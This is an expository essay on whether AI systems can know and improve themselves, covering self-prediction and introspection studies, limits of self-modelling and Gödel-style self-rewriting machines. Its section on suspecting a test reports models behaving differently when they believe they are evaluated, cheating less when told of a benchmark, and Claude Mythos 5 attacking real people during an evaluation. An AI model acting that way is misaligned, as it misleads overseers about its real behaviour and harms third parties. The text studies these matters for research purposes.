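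In a further test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

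These results are good evidence that models have some information about themselves that a dissimilar model lacks. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* offers another explanation for this sort of gap. Models with different training data or learning tendencies may each be better at predicting answers in their own style. A closely related model is a better control, since it shares the style but has no access to the first model's internal states.

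Song and colleagues applied this reasoning to grammar by asking models whether sentences were acceptable and comparing the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) attributes any apparent advantage largely to similarity between models.

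Binder and colleagues found that their models could not beat the guessing rule when asked to predict the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. In predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama scored 74.5%, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. The researchers suggest that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then identifying the property it was asked about, which would explain why it succeeds only with very short answers.

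### How newer models do

The models in that experiment date from 2024. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models, including some from 2026, with nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. They scored each model against a dummy predictor that uses only how often the model behaves in each way. If a model's answer changes in 5% of cases, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time, so the researchers count that as zero skill.

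Current models showed some skill at predicting their own behaviour, but they made simple mistakes. In one case, researchers inserted a short misleading statement into a school arithmetic problem with the answer 623. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had both predicted that the insertion would not change their answer, but GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92% chance that its code for another problem would use one of a list of built-in functions, because that was the standard way to solve it. That reasoning would have fairly described a typical programmer, but only one of the model's five samples used such a function.

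Skill also did not rise consistently with general ability. On questions about whether an edit would change the model's answer, some smaller or mid-tier models had more skill than several of the strongest ones. This counts against the view that self-knowledge develops automatically as systems become more capable.

Zeng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models from three open families on examples of their own behaviour. The models improved overall, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of question left out of the training. But tests of how the gains transferred between models suggested that the training had made the models better at predicting behaviour without clearly giving them privileged access.

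Training of this kind can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, every model that learned to predict itself did so far better than before, but its behaviour changed during training. Premakumar and colleagues' small networks similarly became simpler as they learned to predict themselves. A fair test therefore has to compare a model's predictions with its behaviour after training. Binder and colleagues checked for a related problem by matching how varied the models' answers were before and after training, and their results held.

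The strongest recent evidence for privileged access comes from models' explanations of their own decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers asked a model to explain a decision, then had other models use the explanation to predict what it would do in an altered case. In all five model families, a model's own explanations improved the predictions more than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both expected an employee to quit, but for different reasons. When the researchers raised the employee's education and length of service, the two models gave different answers. All five predicting models got the answer right when they used the model's own explanation and wrong when they used the other model's. The advantage did not systematically grow when models reasoned for longer, which suggests it does not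 come only from models reading their own written reasoning. A test with near-identical models is still needed to rule out a shared style as the cause.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A system with this form of self-knowledge can check its doubtful answers first.

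In the standard test, which Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022, a model estimates whether it will answer a factual question correctly before it answers. A model could do well on this test without knowing anything about itself, because some questions, such as one about an obscure medieval bishop, look hard to anyone. Binder and colleagues describe two ways to address this. One is to test the model on questions very different from those it trained on, where the surface signs of difficulty no longer apply. The other is to check whether a second model, trained on the first one's successes and failures, predicts them equally well. They report that Kadavath and colleagues tried the second check on models of roughly GPT-3's ability and got mixed but generally positive results.

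Their own test measured whether a model's confidence in predictions about itself matched its behaviour. Suppose that, when asked for an animal, a model says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, so a calibrated model asked to predict that letter should say "a" with 70% probability. For Llama 70B on a task like this, self-prediction training reduced the average error in these probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points, while training on another model's behaviour reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples gave only the most likely answer each time, without probabilities, so Llama must have got the information about its less likely answers from somewhere else. Results for other properties were also positive, though weaker for Llama.

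### Noticing a planted thought

Prediction experiments use a model's behaviour to infer whether it has access to its internal states. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this more directly by changing those states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic first published in 2025, he took the pattern of activations for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and added it to a model's activations while the model handled an unrelated request. He had told the model that somebody might inject "thoughts" this way, and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials he injected nothing.

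Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best performers at the time, detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none. They did best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network's layers. The visible text gave no sign of the concept, so the models could not have identified it from general knowledge. They also often reported it before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. Lindsey cautions that the models may still be inventing the rest of what they say about the experience.

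*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out Lindsey's four conditions for an introspective report. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the internal state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. That dependence must not run through text the model has already written. The model must also represent the state *as* a state of its own instead of merely translating it into words. A model with the concept of the sea added to its activations might start writing about waves, but this would not meet the fourth condition.

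Other groups have reproduced the effect in open models, with complications. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), found evidence of introspection beyond what a general tendency to say "yes" would explain, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Their models could detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the injected concept, and often made one up. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), background reading about introspection lowered Llama 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but helped Qwen 32B. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest when the model answered as the helpful assistant that later stages of training produce, and concluded that those stages largely bring out the ability.

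If models can detect a disturbance but not identify its content, they may only be detecting that something is unusual. *Latent Introspection* cites a 2026 critique in which models that reproduced the detection result could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, examined how much a successful report requires. They gave models nine short sentences to read, disturbed the activations for one of them, and asked the models which sentence it was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the disturbed sentence from the activations just before the model answered.

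| Stage of training (OLMo 3 32B) | Linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens (pieces of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe found the sentence almost every time long before the model could report it. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% for a control with shuffled labels. Almost any method of reading the activations can detect a strong disturbance, so a model can report one without having a general ability to inspect itself. Similarly, a person can say which arm somebody has pinched without knowing how she makes decisions. The reports were also fragile, and the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers injected the disturbance a few layers later.

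Rubin and colleagues do not rule out introspection, since they did not establish that the model uses the same trace as the probe. But to improve its own design, a machine would need to know why it makes particular mistakes in ordinary work, which is much harder than locating a large artificial disturbance.

### Suspecting a test

Models also form beliefs about their situation, including whether they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

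The 96% shows that the model readily thinks about its own situation, but it doesn't measure how well the model can tell a test from real work. All of those runs were tests, and the model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is. To measure accuracy, we would need to know how often the model considers this in ordinary use.

Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural audits, and a judge scored how clearly awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. Scores reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that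 Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, the behaviour changed.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, in an environment that tempts it to cheat. Telling the model in one line that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, as the experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, chosen because it was likely to show a change.

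A model's performance on a test may depend less on knowing that it is being tested than on knowing what the test measures. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models at OpenAI and found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Telling it the correct objective or a false one changed performance substantially, in opposite directions. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. An accurate picture of the situation seems to affect results, but the useful knowledge is about the test, so it could equally be part of a model of the environment rather than a self-model.

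A model's wrong beliefs about its situation can be dangerous. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, through software they relied on. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A model can correctly state a fact about its situation and still fail to act on it, which falls short of self-awareness in the functional sense.

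### Self-knowledge and other skills

None of these studies shows that better self-knowledge makes a model better at unrelated tasks or at improving itself. Binder and colleagues came closest to testing whether it helps with unrelated tasks. After training models to predict their own behaviour, they gave them a wider set of tests of what a model knows about itself and its circumstances. Scores rose on a task that resembled the training but did not improve consistently on the others. The training also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves, which knowing their own habits should help with.

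There is only indirect evidence about self-improvement. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), five leading models proposed changes to small machine-learning programs and predicted how each change would affect the score. Models were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were about the same ideas (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). All five underestimated large effects. They were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt than at identifying the changes that would matter most. A system would need the second ability to choose how to modify itself. The study covered eight small tasks, none of which involved training a language model.

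In a direct test, researchers would train one copy of a model to predict its own errors and give another copy the same amount of training on something else. Both copies would then try to improve the same training program with equal computing time.

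## How completely a system can model itself

No machine could model itself in every respect, even with far better access to its own workings than today's language models have. Some of the limits are logical, and others come from computing time. They matter to the argument's second premise, that repeated self-analysis keeps yielding gains, because a system cannot find a flaw it cannot represent, however many passes it makes. But the best-known objection to complete self-knowledge is weaker than it seems.

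### The copy inside the copy

Suppose a chess program takes up one million bytes of memory, and its owner wants it to contain a full copy of itself. Adding the copy brings the program to two million bytes, but the copy shows only the original one million. Replacing it with a copy of the enlarged program brings the total to three million bytes, so the new copy is out of date too. The same happens with every later copy, because a full copy of an *N*-byte program takes up *N* bytes, which leaves no room in the program for anything else.

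*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies similar reasoning to the universe. An accurate simulation run from inside the universe would eventually include beings who run a simulation of their own, and so on. The paper concludes that no computer, however powerful, could simulate a universe from within, though one outside it might.

The regress arises only if the inner copy is as large as the original. A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, as "a million zeros" is. Compression doesn't always work, though, because a program may contain no pattern to exploit. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann found a solution that needs no compression when he asked how a machine could build another like itself. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes his design, which has a constructor that builds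 whatever a blueprint specifies, a copier that duplicates any blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller that operates both. The blueprint describes these three parts but not itself.

To reproduce, the machine first makes two copies of the blueprint. The constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller, and the controller then attaches the other copy to complete the offspring. This avoids a regress because the machine uses the blueprint both as instructions to follow and as an object to copy.

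### A program that prints its own text

The same trick works in English:

> Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following phrase, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this instruction ends up writing the whole instruction. Programmers call a program that does the same thing a quine. In the language Python, one fits on a single line:

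```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The program stores the text between the outer quotation marks as a template named `c`. Inside the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, and `%%` stands for a single percent sign. The last command fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is the entire line. The template is shorter than the program, so the program contains no duplicate of itself, but it can still produce its own text in full.

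Once a program has assembled its own text, it can print it, count its characters, search it for mistakes or run it in a simulation. The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his second recursion theorem, in 1938. For any computable rule *f* that turns every program text into some program text, there is a program *e* that behaves exactly as *f*(*e*) does on every input.

To get the quine, let *f* turn any text *x* into the program "print *x*". The theorem guarantees that some program *e* behaves like "print *e*", so *e* prints its own text. If *f* instead turns *x* into a program that simulates *x* for at most a thousand steps, the theorem guarantees a program that simulates itself for at most a thousand steps. Any program can therefore describe itself completely.

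Storing this description also takes fairly little space. Zhang and colleagues point out that a program built this way contains each of its functions twice, once in working form and once in the description, so a one-million-byte chess program would grow to about two million bytes. Many programs can avoid even this increase by opening the file that holds their code.

The description has to stop somewhere, though. The quine prints its own line but not the Python interpreter, the much larger program that runs it. Including more of the supporting machinery in the description makes a system larger and more complicated, but the system cannot examine or change any machinery it leaves out. In *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, Perrier (2026) argues that constructions like Kleene's work because something outside the description stays fixed and handles it as data.

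### Acting against a forecast

A system can have the complete text of its own program and still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, if a system has to choose 0 or 1, and it first predicts its choice and then does the opposite, its prediction will be wrong.

| Forecast | Choice | Was the forecast right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Suppose a program reads a forecast of whether it will choose 0 or 1, then does the opposite. If the forecast is *P*, the choice is 1 − *P*, so a correct forecast would need *P* = 1 − *P*, which is true only when *P* is one half, and that is not an option. More computing power cannot help, because no correct forecast exists. The program is not random, and an observer who kept the forecast secret could predict it perfectly. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses a program of this kind to show that no algorithm can predict every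 agent's choices. If one existed, an agent could run it on itself and do the opposite.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predicting machine, even a wholly deterministic one, can fully predict its own future states. According to Fink, in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Popper's reasoning rests on a series of predictions, each of which must account for the effects of the one before. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), the brain researcher Donald MacKay makes the point about people. He imagines a scientist who can see everything in your brain and writes a description of the part that would change if you read it. The description may be accurate as long as the scientist keeps it to himself. Believing it would change your brain and make the description out of date, so you would be wrong to believe it. MacKay calls the description "logically indeterminate" for you.

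Fink objects that a prediction could allow for its own effects. MacKay accepts this in simpler cases. For example, someone who reads a report of her own breathing may get excited and breathe faster, but the scientist writing it can correct the figure in advance. Suppose she breathes 12 times a minute plus a quarter of the reported rate. If the reported rate is 16, she breathes 12 + 4 = 16 times a minute, and the report is right.

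A system can foresee its own behaviour in some cases, depending on how it reacts to the forecast. The equation for breathing, *r* = 12 + *r*/4, has a solution, but the contrary chooser's equation has none among the available options, even when the forecast allows for side effects. Fink is right that Popper's general argument leaves room for self-consistent predictions, but the two-option case still shows that no prediction method works for every system.

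This limit does little to hinder self-improvement, because correcting a predicted mistake means acting against the forecast. If the chess program forecasts that it will blunder on move 34 and changes its plan to avoid the blunder, the forecast turns out to be false. To improve, the program needs a conditional forecast that it *would* blunder if it kept to the plan, and that forecast remains true after the plan changes.

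### Why a full self-simulation brings no early answer

Time is a tighter constraint. Suppose the chess program takes a billion steps to choose a move and tries to predict its choice sooner by simulating itself in full. The simulation has to reproduce all billion steps, and each takes at least one real step, so the program gets the prediction no earlier than it would have chosen the move. If the simulation is part of how the program normally chooses, it never finishes, because the simulated program starts a simulation of its own, which starts another, and so on. Cutting the simulation off after a thousand steps prevents this regress, but the simulation then stops before it reaches the answer.

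Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, sketches a proof that any general method for forecasting programs' answers, even one that skips some of their steps, must sometimes take longer than the program it is forecasting. Lloyd concludes that "it is more efficient to be oneself than to simulate oneself". In the proof, all the programs that answer yes or no within some time limit are numbered, so that a program's number can also serve as a question. If a forecaster could work out any of these programs' answers to any question within the same limit, a program *g* could take a number *k*, use the forecaster to find how program *k* would answer question *k*, and give the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so *g* also meets the limit and has a number of its own. When *g* is given its own number as the question, the forecaster must predict *g*'s answer correctly, but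 *g* gives the opposite of whatever the forecaster predicts, so the forecaster cannot exist.

Lloyd's theorem concerns methods that must work for every program and every question, so it does not rule out shortcuts for particular decisions. Lloyd gives an example. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order because she remembered his earlier lunches, and she didn't need to simulate his brain. Lloyd could have predicted his order the same way before he opened the menu.

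These results do not prevent one system from predicting another. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that Alice needs only a little more computing power than Bob to predict what he will do. If she seals her prediction in an envelope until he has acted, he cannot read it and defy it. An overseer with a somewhat faster computer could therefore predict choices that a machine could not predict for itself.

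Shortcuts for predicting a system work best when the system does more work than its decision needs, as Lloyd did with the menu. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* concludes that every universal predictor is too slow for some tasks, including predicting its own highly time-efficient actions. A machine that improves itself by removing wasted steps also removes steps that a forecast could have skipped.

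A language model, for example, performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, which is not enough to simulate that computation in full and also report the result. Consistent with this, Binder and colleagues found that models could predict properties of their own answers only when the answers were very short. A model can perform more steps by writing out its reasoning, but if it writes out the whole answer before describing it, it is no longer making a prediction.

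A system also has trouble knowing how far ahead to trust its own forecasts. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) argues that an agent cannot in general compute how long its predictions will stay accurate in environments where small errors grow exponentially, as they do in weather. Again, the result only rules out a method that works in every such environment. A weather service can still compare its past forecasts with the actual weather and learn that they are poor beyond about ten days.

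Useful self-models therefore leave things out or describe the system as it was earlier. The chess program's finding that it blunders when short of time summarises a thousand games in one sentence, but covers only its use of the clock and leaves out its openings.

A model of the past can be more detailed. When a game is over, the program can replay its own computation step by step, then run it again with more time to see whether it avoids a blunder. This creates no paradox, because the program can no longer change the finished game. But a full replay takes as much computing time as the game did. A program that replayed every game would spend half its time on review. If it replayed one game in twenty, it would spend about 5%, but would rely on those games being typical.

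### What a second and third pass can find

A second pass may find more flaws of the same kind, such as blunders in games outside the first sample. It may also find flaws that earlier ones had hidden. For example, while the program kept running short of time, its owner could not tell how well it played long endgames, because it hardly ever reached one with time to think. Later passes can also examine the analysis itself, as when the program found that its time-trouble warnings came too late.

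Each further layer of self-examination can be expected to bring smaller gains, partly because errors in the analysis often do less harm than the errors it is meant to catch. Suppose that without any warning, the program would lose ten games in a hundred to blunders, and that a warning would prevent seven of those losses. A perfect warning would then save only three more games. If a check on the warning prevents two of those three losses, a perfect check would save only one more.

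The reasoning fails when an error affects everything the system learns about itself. Suppose the program judges its openings, endgames and use of time by how often it beats weak opponents. All its conclusions may then be wrong for games against strong ones. A pass that exposed this error could be worth more than all the earlier ones.

Repeating an analysis and improving it bring different gains. In a made-up example, a system has 100 flaws, 20 of which its method of analysis cannot detect however often it runs. Each pass finds 30% of the remaining detectable flaws, and the system repairs whatever it finds. After *n* passes, an average of 80 × 0.7ⁿ detectable flaws remain, along with the 20 that the method cannot detect.

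| Passes completed | Found in the latest pass | Visible flaws left | Invisible flaws left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 24 | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 39.2 | 20 | 59.2 |
| 3 | 11.8 | 27.4 | 20 | 47.4 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 13.4 | 20 | 33.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 20 | 22.3 |

After five passes, about 13 visible flaws and all 20 invisible ones remain. If each pass takes a day, the system reaches this point in five days. A machine a thousand times faster reaches it in about seven minutes and completes ten passes in under fifteen. By then only about two visible flaws remain. Further passes can remove only those, so the total never falls below 20.

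Suppose that after the fifth pass the system acquires a better method that can detect 15 of the 20 flaws the old one could not. The next pass finds 8.5 flaws, where the old method would have found 4. After five passes with the new method, fewer than 10 flaws remain, compared with 22 after ten passes with the old method alone. The number of flaws the system cannot detect has dropped from 20 to 5.

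The example favours repetition by assuming that the last flaws are as easy to find as the first and that no repair does any harm. If the repairs in each pass introduced three new visible flaws, the number of visible flaws would settle at 10 instead of falling towards zero, because each pass would then find and repair three (30% of 10) and add three.

A system can find out that its method misses something by comparing its actual results with the results its known flaws should produce. If those flaws should make the chess program lose two games in a hundred and it loses twelve, something else is wrong, though the comparison does not show what.

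An outside examiner may also help. If its method also misses one flaw in five, but independently of the system's own misses, it will overlook only about 4 of the 20 flaws that the system cannot see. That independence is hard to achieve. Even a thousand copies of the system would not provide it, because they would all share the system's blind spots.

A new method may also force the system to redo old work. Perrier proves that when an update changes how a system tells things apart, a self-description built on those distinctions will generally change too, except in special cases where the changes cancel out. If the chess program redefines a blunder, it can no longer rely on its old blunder counts.

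Experiments with language models show gains that level off in a similar way. In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own answer. Zhang and colleagues report that the improvement levels off after a few rounds. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which models without outside feedback could not reliably correct their reasoning and often did worse after revising it. This pattern would arise if a model missed the same errors when criticising its answer as when writing it, but it could also have other causes. The evidence is indirect, because the models were revising their answers and not studying their own design. Much stronger models have also appeared since.

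Zhang and colleagues conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself without human help only if it can recover and change an adequate description of itself. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a self-contained program needs such a description to be able to rewrite itself into any other program. But they state that meeting this requirement does not guarantee better performance, which depends on how the system evaluates and chooses its changes. For example, the system with 100 flaws could have a perfect copy of its own code and still miss 20 of them.

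### Reading the code and understanding it

Yudkowsky plausibly claims that a machine might have much better access to its own workings than people have to theirs. But that access wouldn't necessarily bring understanding. People write most ordinary programs in a form that other people can read, whereas a language model's abilities lie mainly in its weights, which training sets automatically and which have no labels or comments.

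The number of weights alone makes it hard for a language model to model itself completely. Zhang and colleagues note that a model's weights are orders of magnitude larger than its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Llama 70B has about 70 billion weights. Even at one token per weight, a model with a million-token window would have to read them in 70,000 separate batches.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that a model can only represent its weights approximately, because weights are numerical and not symbolic. This objection looks weak, because a computer stores each weight as a finite string of digits and can copy it exactly. Kleene's theorem therefore applies to a model's weights as it does to any other text, although working out what the weights do is harder than copying them.

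In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general procedure can take the text of any program and decide a given question about its behaviour, such as whether it will ever print the word "yes". The only exceptions are questions that have the same answer for every program. Individual programs can still be easy to analyse, so the theorem leaves open how hard it is to understand any particular neural network.

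Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside such networks, gives the best evidence on that. Its researchers have almost everything a self-reading machine would have. They can inspect every weight of a model, record every activation, change any of them and run the model again. Yet Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its work, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Jack Lindsey, a member of the team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. The team shifted its focus from that goal to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

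This is strong evidence that complete access alone is not enough. It is weaker evidence about what a future machine could manage, since a more capable system might understand networks that human researchers have not. But that system would itself be a new object of study, and possibly a more complicated one. The self-awareness argument holds only if the system's ability to analyse grows faster than the difficulty of what it has to analyse, and it is not known whether it would.

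Partial accounts of a system have achieved more than attempts at complete ones. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving workable, and that such tools are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

Some partial accounts also identify a specific thing to change. Zhang and colleagues report that Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found patterns of activity that distinguish people and things a model has information about from those it does not. Altering these patterns changed how often the model made up answers. The researchers had found a cause of this fault without explaining the rest of the network.

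Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had already moved his group in this direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes using tasks with testable results to check whether the work helps with safety problems in current models. One influence was Anthropic's study of a single aspect of one model's behaviour, how Claude Sonnet 4.5 responds to being evaluated.

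A machine with an incomplete self-model could still use findings like these to make useful changes to itself. It might not even need the findings. Engineers routinely improve neural networks by trying a change, measuring the result and keeping whatever works, often with little idea why it works. A machine could do the same with its own code. Its progress would then depend on how good its tests were and how many changes it could try, and very little on how well it understood itself.

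## Systems that rewrite themselves

A system turns self-analysis into improvement by repeating a loop. It proposes a change to itself, checks whether the change helps, adopts it if it does, and starts again as the new version. For instance, the chess program might propose playing its openings faster, test the change by playing against its old version, and keep it if the new version wins more often.

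Judging a change usually takes more work than proposing one. Suppose the change would raise the winning rate from 50% to 52%. Luck alone commonly shifts the result of 100 games by five percentage points, so the program needs about 2,500 games before a two-point gain stands out. A proof that the change helps would make the games unnecessary. Researchers have a complete theory of systems that judge changes by proof, but no practical system. The working systems they have built use tests instead, and researchers can measure their gains.

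### Judging by proof: the Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring formulas inspired it.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it, and a proof searcher. Its goal is to maximise its utility, the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

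*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at the present time step *t*, *T* is the machine's last time step, and E is the expected value. Time spent searching counts against the machine because it could have spent that time earning rewards.

The searcher reasons from axioms, statements that the machine takes as given. They describe how the hardware changes from one step to the next, what earns a reward, what the designers know about the environment, and the rules of arithmetic and probability. They also describe the machine's entire initial software, including the searcher. This causes no regress, for the same reason that a quine can print its own text. The machine then works as follows:

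1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. These programs can read any part of the machine's memory.
2. One of them writes a candidate rewrite, a piece of code that would change the machine's software.
3. The machine checks whether the program has also proved the "target theorem", which states that running the candidate now gives a higher utility than leaving the software as it is.
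4. If it has, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace everything, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite made this way is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function. A machine that leaves its software alone keeps searching, so the utility of waiting already includes any better rewrite it might find later. Suppose a candidate would add 10 units of reward, but the machine has an even chance of soon finding one that adds 30. Waiting is then worth about 15 units, so the target theorem is false and the machine keeps searching.

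The proof must also account for how a rewrite affects all later rewrites, because utility counts rewards over the machine's whole remaining life. One successful proof therefore replaces every later pass in the self-awareness argument, and the machine doesn't need a separate level to improve its improver, or another level above that.

The proof is hard to find because the searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of its time. In a language with ten instructions, a program of twenty instructions gets a share of about 10⁻²⁰. If that program needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the searcher needs on the order of 10²³ steps to reach it, or about three million years at a billion steps per second. The factor of 10²⁰ stays the same however hard the task is. The machine could in principle replace its searcher with a faster one, but the slow searcher would first have to find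 the proof that justifies the replacement.

Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some improvements because it cannot prove their value. Schmidhuber replies that people could not do much then either. This reply is weak, because people often adopt changes on good evidence without proof. The axioms can include probabilities, so the machine can handle uncertainty, but somebody has to supply axioms that describe the relevant part of the world accurately. For example, nobody can write axioms that predict how a language model will react to a new software tool.

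### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A Gödel machine that replaces its proof searcher also has to show that the new searcher's proofs will lead to good decisions. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes this hard.

Suppose a parent system takes an action only if its axioms, *T*, prove that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the parent might reason like this:

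1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. Therefore every action the successor takes is safe.

The parent has to prove step 2 from *T*. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only when it also proves *P*. If *T* proved step 2 for all actions, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. The parent can prove step 2 for a single action only if *T* proves that action safe, but the successor was supposed to find such proofs.

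The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, built with the same trick as the quine. Let *S* be the sentence "If *T* proves *S*, then *P*", and assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".

1. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Since *T* can verify its own proofs, it also proves that it proves *S*. From these two results it can derive *P*.
2. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*". Together with the assumption, this gives "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
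3. That statement is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*.
4. By step 1, *T* therefore proves *P*.

If *P* is a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that a consistent *T* cannot prove its own consistency. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, so the machine relies on something it cannot prove.

One way round the obstacle is to give the parent stronger axioms than its successor. A parent that has *T* plus the axiom "whatever *T* proves is true" can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. But the axioms then get weaker with each replacement, so a system that starts with ten extra layers runs out after ten replacements. Another way is for the successor to submit each proof to a checker before acting on it. Checking a proof is much faster than finding one, but the checker then has to stay in place.

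Another approach uses probability instead of certainty. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system that assigns probabilities to statements can consistently treat its own probabilities as accurate to within any margin, however small. Perrier also mentions "tiling" agents, which are designed to approve successors of the same kind.

Too much trust causes a different problem, the procrastination paradox, which Perrier cites from work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but any day will do. If each day it can prove that tomorrow's version will press the button, it leaves the job to that version, and no version ever presses it.

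None of this limits how good a successor can be. Engineers routinely replace software with better versions without proving that every later decision will be right. Löb's theorem is an obstacle only for a system that requires such a proof before it changes itself, and that kind of system would probably make few changes anyway.

### Judging by test: the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with benchmark scores. The system improves coding agents, which combine a language model with ordinary code that gives the model its instructions, tools and working routine. An agent can edit all of this code, but not the model's weights, the benchmark or the procedure that decides which agents to develop further.

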